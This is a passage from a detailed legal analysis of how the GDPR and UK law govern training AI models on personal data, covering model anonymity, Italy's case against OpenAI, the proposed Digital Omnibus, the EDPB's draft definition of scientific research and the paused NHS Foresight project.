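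The lab does worse than Meta on expectations, because people who post on Facebook know that Facebook has their posts but have never heard of the lab. The EDPB regards scraping as risky because it gathers data indiscriminately and people often don't know about it. The lab therefore has to build safeguards that Meta could simply add to its app. It could announce the project through Low German associations, invite people to submit usernames for exclusion before collection, and wait a few months before training. It should also obey websites' technical instructions against scraping, and skip groups on sensitive subjects such as illness.

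Article 9 still applies to posts about religion or health in the remaining groups. The lab may be able to rely on a national research law to process these posts, but that would be much harder for Meta because its products are commercial.

A public university relying on its public-interest task would not have to balance interests in the same way, but it would still have to show that the processing is necessary. The people whose data it used would have a weaker right to object, because Article 21 lets a university continue research that is necessary for a public-interest task.

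If the lab publishes its model for anyone to download, it loses one of its advantages over Meta. Outsiders could then try to extract the training data. Whether they could succeed also determines whether the model itself is personal data.

### When a trained model is anonymous

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The list has no entry for any particular person, so developers have argued that the GDPR stops applying once training ends, even if it applied to the dataset.

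Veale and colleagues challenged this view in 2018 with two attacks from computer security. In model inversion, an attacker who has a model and already knows some facts about a person uses the model's answers to infer other facts from the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a person's record was in the training data, for instance by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information, for example if everyone in the dataset was a patient at the same clinic. Veale and colleagues compared models that are open to such attacks with pseudonymised data, and concluded that the law could treat some models as personal data too.

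Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. Its commissioner abandoned that position during the Cologne hearing, according to Pesch's two sources. In the meantime, researchers had repeatedly extracted training text, including contact details, from language models.

According to the EDPB, some models clearly contain personal data because their purpose is to reproduce them, such as a model that imitates one person's voice. Authorities must decide case by case whether other models do. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone could obtain them by querying it, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities apply the GDPR's usual test, which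 considers the means reasonably likely to be used, given their cost, the time required and the available technology.

Whether a model meets this standard depends heavily on who can access it. A model that only a company's employees can use faces fewer plausible attackers than one anybody can download. A filter that blocks phone numbers in a chatbot's replies reduces the risk that users will extract them by asking questions, but does nothing against someone who has the weights. Releasing Llama's weights therefore made it much harder for Meta to claim that the model is anonymous.

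To support such a claim, a developer can show that it chose its sources carefully, removed personal data, and used training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's data can change the result much. The developer should also test the model against known attacks, although passing a test shows only that the model resists that attack. If an authority cannot confirm the claim from the documents, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to prove compliance.

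The objection to this approach is that developers must prove that personal data cannot be extracted from the model about any of perhaps hundreds of millions of people. The EDPB eases this burden by considering only means that are reasonably likely to be used, so a theoretical attack that is extremely expensive need not count. But a large language model would still not qualify as anonymous if ordinary prompting could make it output one real person's address. The simplest course for most developers is to assume that the GDPR applies to the model.

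A language model may invent a criminal record for a real person, and the EDPB accepts that inaccurate information inferred from a model can also be personal data. Pesch writes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a model memorised a false statement or made it up, because they cannot see the training data.

### What unlawful training means for the model

If an authority finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully, it can fine the developer, restrict the processing for a time, or order the developer to erase some or all of the dataset, or even the model itself. The measure must be proportionate, so the authority may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. The EDPB distinguishes three situations for people who use the model later.

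| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The developer uses its own model, which still contains personal data | Decided case by case; the unlawful training counts against the developer when it relies on legitimate interests again |
| Another organisation uses a model that still contains personal data | That organisation must check beforehand, as far as the risk requires, whether the training was lawful |
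| The model is truly anonymous | The unlawful training does not affect later use, though new personal data that users enter remain protected |

A hospital that installs someone else's language model is in the second situation. It cannot audit the whole training set, and the EDPB does not ask it to. It should find out where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach, especially if it plans a risky use of the model. A developer of a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act must declare that the system complies with data-protection law, but the hospital cannot treat that declaration as proof of compliance.

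An obvious criticism of the rule for anonymous models is that a company could take data unlawfully, train on them, and keep the benefit as long as nobody can get the data back out. The EDPB says that authorities can still act against the original training and that claiming a model is anonymous is not enough. But deleting the model, the strongest remedy, may look disproportionate when the finished model no longer puts anyone's privacy at risk. A fine would then be the main deterrent.

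National law can be stricter. Italy's data-protection code says that nobody may use personal data processed in breach of the rules.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted earlier and more forcefully than the Irish authority. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, after adding information and a way to object to training.

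The Garante announced its final decision in December 2024, three days after the EDPB adopted its Opinion. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not properly informed the people concerned. It also criticised OpenAI for not reporting a data breach to it and not checking users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

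The Garante found that OpenAI had not settled on a legal basis before it began training its chatbot. It did not rule out legitimate interests as a basis for such training. Earlier in 2024, the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce had looked at OpenAI's reliance on legitimate interests but offered only preliminary views. According to the law firm William Fry, the taskforce distinguished collecting data, preparing it and initial training from later training on users' prompts, so a developer has to justify each stage.

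Meta did its compliance work before training, the point on which the Garante had faulted OpenAI. It consulted its regulator more than a year before training started, and by the time training began it had a written balancing test, an impact assessment and a working objection form. OpenAI had released its product first and dealt with regulators afterwards. OpenAI also had no direct relationship with most of the people whose web pages it had used, so its position was more like the lab's than Meta's.

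The annulment cancelled OpenAI's fine, but it does not bind authorities or courts in other countries. OpenAI opened its European headquarters in Ireland in February 2024, and the Garante passed the file to the DPC in case any breach had continued after that date. Future disputes over OpenAI's training will therefore mostly start in Dublin, as Meta's did.

### The Digital Omnibus: a proposed rule for AI training

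The Digital Omnibus, a proposed EU law, might settle part of this argument. The Commission's text contained a new Article 88c that would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems and models, unless people's rights outweighed those interests or another law required consent. Its safeguards included an unconditional right to object.

Council drafts from spring 2026 left the article out, but the position that the governments agreed on 21 October 2026 restored it as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the balancing test would still apply, because the new article refers to the existing legal basis in Article 6. The Council would also require safeguards and apply the right to object under Article 21 to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. But Article 21 requires people to give a reason for objecting, so the Council's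 right to object is weaker than the one the Commission proposed. Meta would not have to accept every objection, though it could continue to do so.

The Council also adopted a rule on sensitive data that remain in training sets. Companies could hold such data only if they had not collected them on purpose. They would have to delete any they found or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. This would replace the Cologne court's strained reading of Article 9 with an explicit exception. It would also relieve developers of the problem that bulk collection picks up sensitive data, though companies that don't look for such data would seldom have to delete any.

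The Council of the EU says its position simplifies overlapping rules. Business groups mainly want certainty. CIPL (2025), a think tank that works with companies on privacy policy, argues that legitimate interests are often the most appropriate basis for AI training, with different safeguards for narrow tools and general-purpose models. On this view, the article would mostly confirm what the DPC, the EDPB and the Cologne court had already accepted, and companies would not have to defend that basis country by country.

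Schrems calls the plan "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The group argues that the phrase "in the context of AI" would cover almost any use, including old chats and data about people who were never customers. It expects American companies to benefit most because European firms lack comparable data and capital. It also objects that the Commission chose a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights.

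noyb overstates its case when it says that processing for AI would automatically be lawful, if Cornelißen is right that the balance remains. But it has a point about the safeguards, because the duties that the Council mentions already apply to any processing. The important question is how courts would read the article. If they took it only as confirmation that AI development can be a legitimate interest, Meta would gain little, since it passes that step already. If they took it as a sign that lawmakers want the balance to favour developers, people with old posts would find it much harder to win.

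The governments' opposition had little to do with these arguments. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany as a supporter of the AI article. Germany wanted an impact assessment beforehand and objected to the new rules on cookies.

The package also includes proposals on pseudonymised data, the definition of scientific research and automated decisions. A separate part, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026 and did not change the GDPR's rules on training. The European Parliament expects to agree its position on the data rules in February 2027. It must do so before it can start negotiating with the Council and the Commission, and any part of the AI article may still change.

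## The EU's 2026 research guidelines: when does building a model count as scientific research?

The GDPR gives scientific research several privileges but never defines the term. A university lab could therefore have more freedom than Meta to train the same kind of model on the same public posts, if only the lab's work counted as scientific research. Recital 159 gives the term a broad meaning that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, so an AI company could try to claim that most of its engineers' work qualifies. In April 2026 the EDPB proposed a test in its draft Guidelines 1/2026, and EU lawmakers are now debating a definition for the GDPR itself.

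### What the label changes

| Subject | Ordinary rule | Rule for scientific research |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse for a new purpose | The controller checks whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one | The GDPR presumes that it is |
| Storage | No longer than the original purpose requires | Longer, for later research in a specified area |
| Consent | For a specific purpose | May cover an area of research |
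| Notice, for data from elsewhere | Each person, unless an exception applies | The exceptions apply to research in particular |
| Erasure | On a valid request | The controller may refuse if erasure would seriously impair the research |
| Objection | The controller needs compelling grounds to continue | The controller may refuse if the research is necessary for a public-interest task |

All of this depends on the safeguards that Article 89 requires. According to the EDPB, researchers should use anonymous data when that is enough for the purpose, pseudonymised data when it is not, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. The OkCupid team would not have met this standard, because its analysis did not need usernames. Depending on the risk, a controller may also need an oversight committee, a secure system in which researchers analyse data without downloading them, or a promise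 not to use the results to influence the people studied.

The notice exceptions cover only data that the controller obtained from somebody else. A platform that reuses its own users' data for research must tell them beforehand, and the EDPB warns controllers not to knowingly delete contact details if they expect to do such research. For data from other sources, individual notice may take disproportionate effort if the dataset is very large and many contact details are out of date, or if the data are more than ten years old. Researchers may also withhold notice if it would defeat the study. In one EDPB example, social scientists examine reports of suspected child abuse from teachers, doctors and police officers. The researchers obtain ethical approval and pseudonymise the data, but they need not tell the accused parents, because the parents would object if they knew.

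Refusing a request for erasure is hard to justify. The EDPB gives the example of an institute that studies the history of a piece of open-source software. A programmer who has changed his first name asks it to delete an entry showing the old one, and the institute may refuse because it needs a record of who wrote the code at each point for its research. Refusal is easier to justify when a study has few participants than when it has thousands, as the narcolepsy lab's does.

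Public universities can refuse objections more easily, and so can private bodies that rely on legitimate interests if their research coincides with a public interest. Private bodies must still consider the circumstances of the person objecting, since a rare disease, for example, may make someone recognisable even in pseudonymised data.

### The six factors

Comments on the draft were due by 25 June 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), and no final version had appeared by early December. It could take a while, since the EDPB took about two years to finalise its guidelines on legitimate interests. It adopted that draft in October 2024 and the final text, *Guidelines 1/2024* (EDPB, 2026), on 10 November 2026.

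The EDPB would presume that a project is scientific research if it meets all six of these factors:

1. Method: the researchers work systematically, for example by testing a hypothesis under a research plan. An exploratory project may have a stated objective instead.
2. Ethical standards: they follow those of their field, which include respect for people's autonomy, transparency, accountability and oversight.
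3. Verifiability: others can criticise the methods, data and conclusions, normally through peer review. The team shares its results, with allowance for trade secrets and intellectual property.
4. Independence: qualified researchers choose the questions and methods and are free to publish, whoever employs them.
5. Aim: the work is meant to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, even if it also serves a commercial interest.
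6. Contribution: it could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

A controller can still argue that a project missing one of the factors is research, but it has to justify the claim, and each missing factor weakens its case.

The second factor ties data-protection law to ethics review. At Duke, the researchers' departure from the approved plan was a matter between them and their board, but under the EDPB's test it would also count against classifying the project as scientific research, and so against every privilege in the table above. The factor does not require a committee's approval for every project, because it refers to the standards of the relevant field. Machine learning has weak standards for ethics review. Santy, Rani and Choudhury found that language-processing researchers seldom seek a board's approval, so a company might argue that scraping without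 review is normal practice in its field. The EDPB's mention of oversight counts against that argument, but it does not settle who must provide the oversight.

The EDPB's main AI example is a fictional start-up, GSPM AI, that wants to study bias in generative models. It applies for funding from a foundation that lets researchers choose their own hypotheses but funds only projects with established methods, ethical review and public results. GSPM AI forms a joint group with a university's faculty of robotics and AI, and the university's ethics board reviews the plan. The group then publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB concludes that this is scientific research, even though GSPM AI may use the results commercially.

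The counter-example meets none of the factors. A retailer's marketing staff analyse its online sales to learn what different groups of customers buy and how often they return. They do this to plan the company's marketing, and nobody outside the company sees the results.

Both cases are easy to decide. GSPM AI gets nearly everything it needs from its partners, since the foundation's conditions supply the method and the university supplies the ethics board and qualified staff. The EDPB gives no example of an AI company doing research alone. Its example of a company's clinical trial is not much help, because medicine has established rules on research plans and ethics committees that AI development lacks.

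The EDPB accepts that building datasets for others may also count as research. This includes filtering, labelling and pseudonymising data, if the work has a clear research objective, and running a repository for later projects. In its example, a public agency lets approved researchers analyse pupils' records remotely if they have a detailed plan and make their results public. CommonPool's curators set no such conditions and allowed commercial use, so distributing the dataset would be harder to justify as research than their own experiments.

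### A commercial model and an academic benchmark

Applying the factors to two other hypothetical projects gives less certain answers. In the first, a company pre-trains a language model (the long initial stage of training on general text) on three billion scraped web pages and plans to sell access to a chatbot. In the second, a university group copies 5,000 health questions people have posted online and asks doctors to write the correct answers, creating a benchmark, which is a fixed test for comparing models.

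| Factor | The company | The benchmark group |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Probably met, since engineers plan and test each training run | Met |
| Ethical standards | Doubtful without independent oversight | Met if a committee reviewed the project; unclear if the university decided that it needed no review |
| Verifiability | Not met if the data and methods stay secret | Met, since others can run the test |
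| Independence | Doubtful: the staff are qualified, but managers set the goal and decide what to publish | Met, unless a sponsor controls the results |
| Aim | Doubtful, since the aim is a product | Met |
| Contribution | Possible | Met if the test measures something new |

The company's training run would probably not qualify as scientific research. The company could cite the allowance for trade secrets and the reference to "technological development" in Recital 159. But if it discloses neither its data nor its methods, outsiders have nothing to verify.

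The answer becomes less clear as the company publishes more. Suppose it releases the model, describes the training data and publishes a peer-reviewed paper on how the choice of web pages affects accuracy. One training run then serves both an experiment and a product. The EDPB accepts that a controller may collect data for several purposes, including research, but it does not explain how to treat a single training run that serves more than one. On a cautious reading, the privileges cover only the research. Article 5 supports this reading, because it allows longer storage only for data that the controller will process solely for research or a few similar purposes, such as archiving.

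Training that does not count as scientific research can still be lawful. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, describe legitimate interests as a basis that private bodies often use for such scraping. A company relying on this basis would have to pass the ordinary balancing test without the extra weight that research usually receives.

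The benchmark group can more easily qualify as doing scientific research, but that does not settle whether it may publish the questions. The EDPB considers publishing directly identifiable data normally appropriate only with consent or in certain fields, such as political science about politicians. The group should therefore reword the questions so that searching for their text does not turn up the originals. It also needs an Article 9 exception for the health data. The group would struggle to refuse an erasure request, because it can delete one question out of 5,000 and release a new version, although scores on the two versions would not be strictly comparable.

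The scientific research label applies only to the group's own work. A company that downloads the benchmark and uses its questions to tune a chatbot has to apply the factors to its own project.

### What presumed compatibility removes, and what it leaves

The presumption is most useful to organisations that already hold data. A controller that wants to use personal data for a new purpose must normally apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which covers the link between the two purposes, the context of the collection, the kind of data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. If Meta's training had counted as research, the company could have skipped this test.

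The presumption does not remove any other requirement. The controller must still show that the project is research and that it has a legal basis, an Article 9 exception for any special-category data, and suitable safeguards. It must also inform people or show that an exception to that duty applies.

The EDPB treats compatibility and lawfulness as separate questions, so a controller relying on the presumption of compatibility must still check whether the original legal basis suits the new project. Legitimate interests or a public-interest task will often be suitable, but consent and legal obligation often will not, because each covers a specific purpose. Some researchers could argue that the presumption supplies the legal basis as well, because under Recital 50 compatible further processing needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection, and research counts as a lawful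 further use. However, the GDPR lists lawfulness and purpose limitation as separate principles, which supports the EDPB's position, and a recital cannot override an article.

The EDPB gives the example of a private institute that collects public social-media posts to study how people write a dialect. The institute then wants to use the posts to build an app that helps speakers with their spelling, and to study how their writing improves. The second project needs no compatibility test because it is also research. But the institute must repeat the balancing test for legitimate interests, in which the value of research to society counts in its favour.

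The presumption covers a move into research but not a move from research to commerce, so the institute would need to apply the full test if it decided to sell the app. The same rule limits a company's ability to get around the GDPR by training a model as research and then turning it into a product. As long as the model contains personal data, the commercial use requires its own assessment. The rule does not affect a truly anonymous model.

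The presumption also applies when one organisation shares data with another. If a hospital gives records to a university for research, neither has to run the compatibility test. Each still needs its own legal basis, and national law may add conditions for health data.

### Broad and dynamic consent

Researchers who rely on consent often cannot name every future project when they collect the data. With broad consent, a person agrees to the use of their data in a defined area of research, and several controllers can rely on the same consent. With dynamic consent, the controller asks for consent again for each new project or stage, once it knows the purpose.

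The EDPB describes a network of university hospitals that asks patients for broad consent to use their pseudonymised treatment records for research in a list of medical disciplines. An independent ethics committee must approve each project, and the network announces each one on a website and in a newsletter. After five years, the hospitals stop adding new data about a patient unless the patient consents again. If the network wants to include another discipline, it asks patients to consent to that too.

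A controller can combine the two methods, as this network does. The EDPB expects a separate request whenever a project falls outside the agreed area or what participants would reasonably expect. To judge those expectations, the controller should, if possible, consult groups that represent the participants. It may also need an oversight body, which can include a participants' representative and experts in the field and in data protection.

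By this standard, consent to "AI development" would probably be too vague, because a patient could not tell whether a scan would train a tumour detector or a general chatbot. Consent to the use of scans to train cancer-detection systems would be closer to the EDPB's examples, such as genetic research to find better treatments.

Dynamic consent gives people more control, but the controller has to keep contact details that the research itself may not need. People who do not answer also drop out of later projects, which can make the data less representative. The EDPB considers dynamic consent most suitable where researchers stay in regular contact with participants. Such contact is more likely in a long medical study than in a collection of web text.

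People can withdraw under either method, but earlier processing remains lawful. Whether the controller must also alter an already trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data.

### The proposed definition in EU law

The six factors would guide authorities but would not bind courts. The Digital Omnibus would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR that would bind both. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, argues on behalf of researchers, universities and libraries that this definition could also influence other EU law, because no EU law yet defines research in its operative provisions and the Commission is considering a copyright exception for research.

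The Commission's November 2025 text covers "any research which can also support innovation", such as technological development. The research must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest. Unlike the EDPB's factors, this definition does not mention independence, method or verifiable results. The company with the secret training run would be more likely to qualify under this definition, although it would still have to show an aim beyond its own product.

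Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, lead the European Parliament's work on the file as rapporteurs. Their joint draft report of June 2026 left the Commission's definition largely unchanged, but according to Wyber they have since proposed opposing versions. Salla's follows the model that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses for research and development, and would probably suit companies that develop new technology. Kaljurand's omits the sentence on commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest, which would shut out most commercial pre-training.

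Other members want to settle explicitly whether AI development can count as scientific research. Some amendments would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can be scientific research if the general conditions are met. These would change little, since the general conditions would still decide each case. Amendments from far-left and far-right parties would exclude the development, training or optimisation of AI, which would be a large change for universities as well as companies. A university's work training small models to find out why they become biased might no longer count as scientific research, and neither might a chatbot developer's work. Wyber objects that such an exclusion would conflict with the Commission's campaign to attract AI researchers to Europe.

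Some members would rather have no definition, because they fear it would become a basis for weaker data protection. The member states' governments took a similar position at first and dropped the definition from their first draft in early 2026. EDRi welcomed the change on behalf of European digital-rights groups in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The definition was back by April, and the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) states that the new wording drew on the governments' contributions and the EDPB's draft guidelines.

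The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a text prepared for ambassadors in June, requires research to be autonomous and independent and to aim at increasing society's knowledge and wellbeing. Research must also generate or complement scientific knowledge, follow a systematic method and ethical standards, and produce verifiable and transparent results. This list is close to the EDPB's but stricter in one respect, because a project must meet every element to qualify, while under the EDPB's draft it can miss a factor. The company that publishes nothing would therefore probably fail, though an accompanying recital allows for trade secrets and confirms that private companies can do research and use the results commercially. The governments settled their position in October, so details may have changed since June.

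The Council of the EU would also close the gap in the notice rules by letting a controller that reuses its own data for research skip individual notice if giving it would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. The controller would have to make the information public instead. A platform with working accounts could hardly argue that messaging its users takes disproportionate effort, so the change would mainly help hospitals and others with old records.

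Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, issued its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* on 27 November 2026. It supports a definition of scientific research and welcomes the Council's progress, but wants the test to depend on the nature and methods of the research rather than on its expected contribution to innovation. It also wants the definition to cover basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. Reproducibility research matters in machine learning, where a team that repeats someone else's experiment may find nothing new and still do useful science.

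### The British definition

The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already defined scientific research in legislation. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or not. The definition has no separate conditions on independence, publication or ethical standards, and it requires a public interest only for studies of public health. The Act also expressly permits consent to an area of research if it is consistent with recognised ethical standards, whereas in the EU such broad consent rests on a recital and the EDPB's guidance.

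A company that pre-trains a model in Britain can therefore make a simpler argument, because the test there depends mostly on the word "reasonably". It could still lose, since building a product with known methods is engineering rather than science. But it would not fail merely for keeping its results secret, as it probably would under the Council's wording. A company that trains one model on data covered by both regimes would have to meet the stricter EU test for the European data or not claim to be doing scientific research with it.

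## England's Foresight model: training on health records

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight on the records of about 57 million patients of England's National Health Service (NHS) to predict people's future health. On 29 May 2025, three weeks after the public announcement, NHS England, which manages the health service, paused the project. Doctors' organisations had objected that the team was using family doctors' records, which the NHS had collected for Covid-19 research, for another purpose. Foresight almost certainly counts as scientific research under the broad British definition, but this did not prevent the pause.

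### The model and its data

Foresight works much like a language model, but it predicts medical events instead of words. Its developers turn each patient's coded history into a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis of diabetes, a prescription and a hospital admission, and train a network to predict the next one. The trained model can estimate how likely an outcome is and when it might happen.

*Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier version built from doctors' free-text notes at two London NHS trusts and from a public American dataset on intensive-care patients. A program called MedCAT first extracted the medical concepts from the text. The researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), give the number of patients from King's College Hospital as 1.5 million.

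The national version is far larger. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes data on about 57 million people, with over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, dated between November 2018 and December 2023. That is about 175 events per person. *The Adolescent Health Study*, a post by the medical-privacy campaign group medConfidential, puts the number of people at 55 million. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the project used Llama 2, Meta's openly available language model. Meta had no access to the records.

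The researchers trained Foresight inside a secure data environment, where approved users can analyse records but cannot take copies away. England has one national environment and 11 regional ones, according to NHS England. Such systems commonly follow the "Five Safes", which *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) sets out. Under these rules, staff reduce and de-identify the data, approve each project, authorise trained researchers, block unapproved transfers, and check results before release. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power for Foresight but could not see the data or the model. The model also had to stay inside the environment.

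### The approvals

In 2020 the government directed general practitioners (GPs) in England to hand over patients' coded records for Covid-19 purposes. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the UK's data-protection regulator, describes the collection as the whole coded GP history of everyone who had not opted out through their practice.

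NHS England's predecessor then agreed to share data with a group of universities for research on Covid-19 and heart disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), ran the programme. HDR UK is a charity that serves as the national institute for health data science. Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025) reproduces a health minister's account that independent advisers reviewed the agreement on eight dates between June 2020 and November 2022, and that a group representing GPs gave advice in June 2020 and July 2021.

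The programme's own board approved individual projects, which the advisers did not review. According to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), each project also needed the consent of an NHS England representative on the board. The minister listed 71 projects, including Foresight, whose official title describes a model of "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic".

Foresight therefore had approval from the body the agreement named. But medConfidential dates the project's start to 2023, about two years after the GPs' group last gave advice. That group had considered research on a disease, and nobody asked it about a generative model.

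### The objection and the pause

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the GPs' professional body, said they had not known about the training. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that their joint committee asked NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer investigated. According to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, it also defended the project by pointing out that the GPs' group had reviewed the agreement. The group had not reviewed Foresight itself.

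According to medConfidential's complaint, NHS England also stopped letting the programme's board approve its own projects. It sent the pending projects to its independent Advisory Group for Data, which declined to support most of them in June 2025. The group later accepted rewritten applications, which suggests that the board had applied a lower standard but that many of the projects could be fixed.

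medConfidential says Foresight's team never applied to the advisory group, and the project remains paused. In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. In the passage medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions and calculated results inside the secure environment, but had not yet asked to export them.

The ICO's view is known mainly at second hand. medConfidential reports that the ICO treated NHS England as the controller and accepted HDR UK's statement that HDR UK was not one. It also reports that the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid-19 project but found that the team had not followed NHS England's rules. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests. medConfidential writes in *Health data research in an AI-enabled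 world* (2026) that the investigation report seems not to be public.

### Six separate questions

The legal basis was probably the easiest part to establish. NHS England collected the GPs' records under a government direction, and universities can rely on their public-interest task, as the narcolepsy lab could. The minister did not name a basis in the answers, but wrote that the agreement let "the data controllers" approve projects. This seems to include the universities, which fits poorly with the ICO's reported view that NHS England was responsible.

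Health records are special-category data, so the project also needed an Article 9 exception. British law has exceptions for public health and for public-interest research with suitable safeguards, and neither requires consent. RCGP chair Kamila Hawthorne said that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data "beyond what they've given permission for". But nobody had asked patients for permission in 2020 either, and they could only opt out.

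Medical confidentiality is a separate duty that English judges developed long before data-protection law. Ali (2026), a GP, stresses in the opinion piece *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each practice is the controller of its own records and answers for how it shares them. Ministers can set aside the duty of confidence for particular purposes, as they did for Covid-19. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held that pharmacists would not breach confidence by passing anonymised prescription data to a company for payment. Researchers who work without names might therefore respect confidentiality and still be processing personal data under the GDPR.

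An NHS research ethics committee in Newcastle approved the whole programme in 2020, including the use of de-identified records without consent, but it could not widen the purpose for which GPs had supplied the data. Unlike the Duke researchers, Foresight's team apparently used the approval route it had been given, but that route allowed a novel project to proceed without independent scrutiny.

The main dispute was whether Foresight counted as Covid-19 research, the only use that the government's direction and the data-sharing agreement permitted. If it did not, good security could not make up for the missing permission. The GDPR's presumption that research is compatible with the original purpose would not have helped either, because the limit came from the direction and the agreement.

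Whether opt-outs should have applied also depends on the project's scope. Patients can register a national data opt-out against the use of their records for research and planning. NHS England did not apply it to the pandemic data, and medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for pandemic purposes. For a general health model, the team would have needed another justification for including patients who had opted out.

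Public trust matters even if training on the records was lawful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports roughly 60,000 additional NHS data opt-outs in four months, which a minister attributed to mistrust of Palantir, an American company that supplies software to the NHS. Foresight did not cause that rise, but its developers' main argument depends on having nearly everybody's records, so any dispute that makes people opt out could weaken it.

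### Was Foresight Covid-19 research?

The developers can point to the project's title, its approval and their tests, in which the model predicted direct and indirect outcomes of Covid-19. Their slides state that the data were available only for Covid-19 research. medConfidential says this restriction was barely mentioned until the outcry, but *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes*, Digital Health's account of the launch, reported it.

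The Foresight researchers have a good reason for wanting the whole population's records. A single hospital or region has few patients with any given rare disease, and national data include minority groups that research often leaves out. The pandemic also affected people who never caught the virus, for example by delaying cancer diagnoses, so a model of its effects needs to cover much more than infections. The records also never left the NHS environment.

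Doctors argue that GPs shared the records for a limited purpose and remain accountable to their patients for them. The RCGP (2025) was concerned about use "beyond its scope, in this case to train an AI programme". The launch publicity supported this concern. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes using the model to predict hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses, with the aim of providing more preventive care at scale. NHS England's case study includes a plan to expand beyond Covid-19 research.

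A plan to expand is not a breach, since the team could have asked for permission first. The harder problem is that a general model learns from all its training data. Foresight was tested on Covid-19 but trained on more than 40,000 types of event, so the Covid-19 limit restricted the questions the researchers could ask but hardly restricted what the model learned. If "indirect outcomes" includes any illness that the pandemic made worse, the limit excludes very little. The doctors have the stronger argument, though a narrower model might have answered the Covid-19 questions less well, and an independent adviser would have asked for a comparison of the two.

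The expected benefits are also hard to assess. medConfidential asks what the claims of success were based on if no results had left the environment. The researchers could see their own results, so the claims may well be right, but nobody outside could check them. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, Wahbi El-Bouri of the University of Liverpool warned that NHS data often have gaps and errors, and contain little about healthy people because patients come to the NHS when something is already wrong.

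### Why pseudonymised records usually remain personal data

Among Foresight's supporters, the British Heart Foundation called the records "anonymous", while NHS England called them "de-identified", a term the GDPR does not define. NHS England had pseudonymised the records by replacing direct identifiers, such as names and NHS numbers, with a code that keeps each patient's events together. The code is necessary because a model can learn how illnesses develop only if each patient's events are linked.

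The same code makes people recognisable. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. The children's birth dates have been removed, but the dates of her maternity care remain and are almost certainly unique to her. Even two dates will often fit only one woman. About 1,600 women give birth in England on an average day, and perhaps 600 of them have another baby within four years, spread over more than a thousand possible days. A neighbour who remembers both birthdays and has access to the records could find her and read about her depression or her abortion.

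Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford said in comments collected by the Science Media Centre that the detail that makes the records valuable for AI also makes them very hard to anonymise. Removing more detail, such as by replacing dates with years, would lower the risk but spoil the sequences Foresight depends on.

Secure environments also reduce the risk, because the neighbour has no access and a researcher who looked someone up would break the rules on a monitored system. The GDPR's test of identifiability takes such controls into account. They could make the data anonymous for some people who handle it, but the records remain personal data for NHS England, which can still link the codes to patients.

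### The SRB ruling and Article 25a

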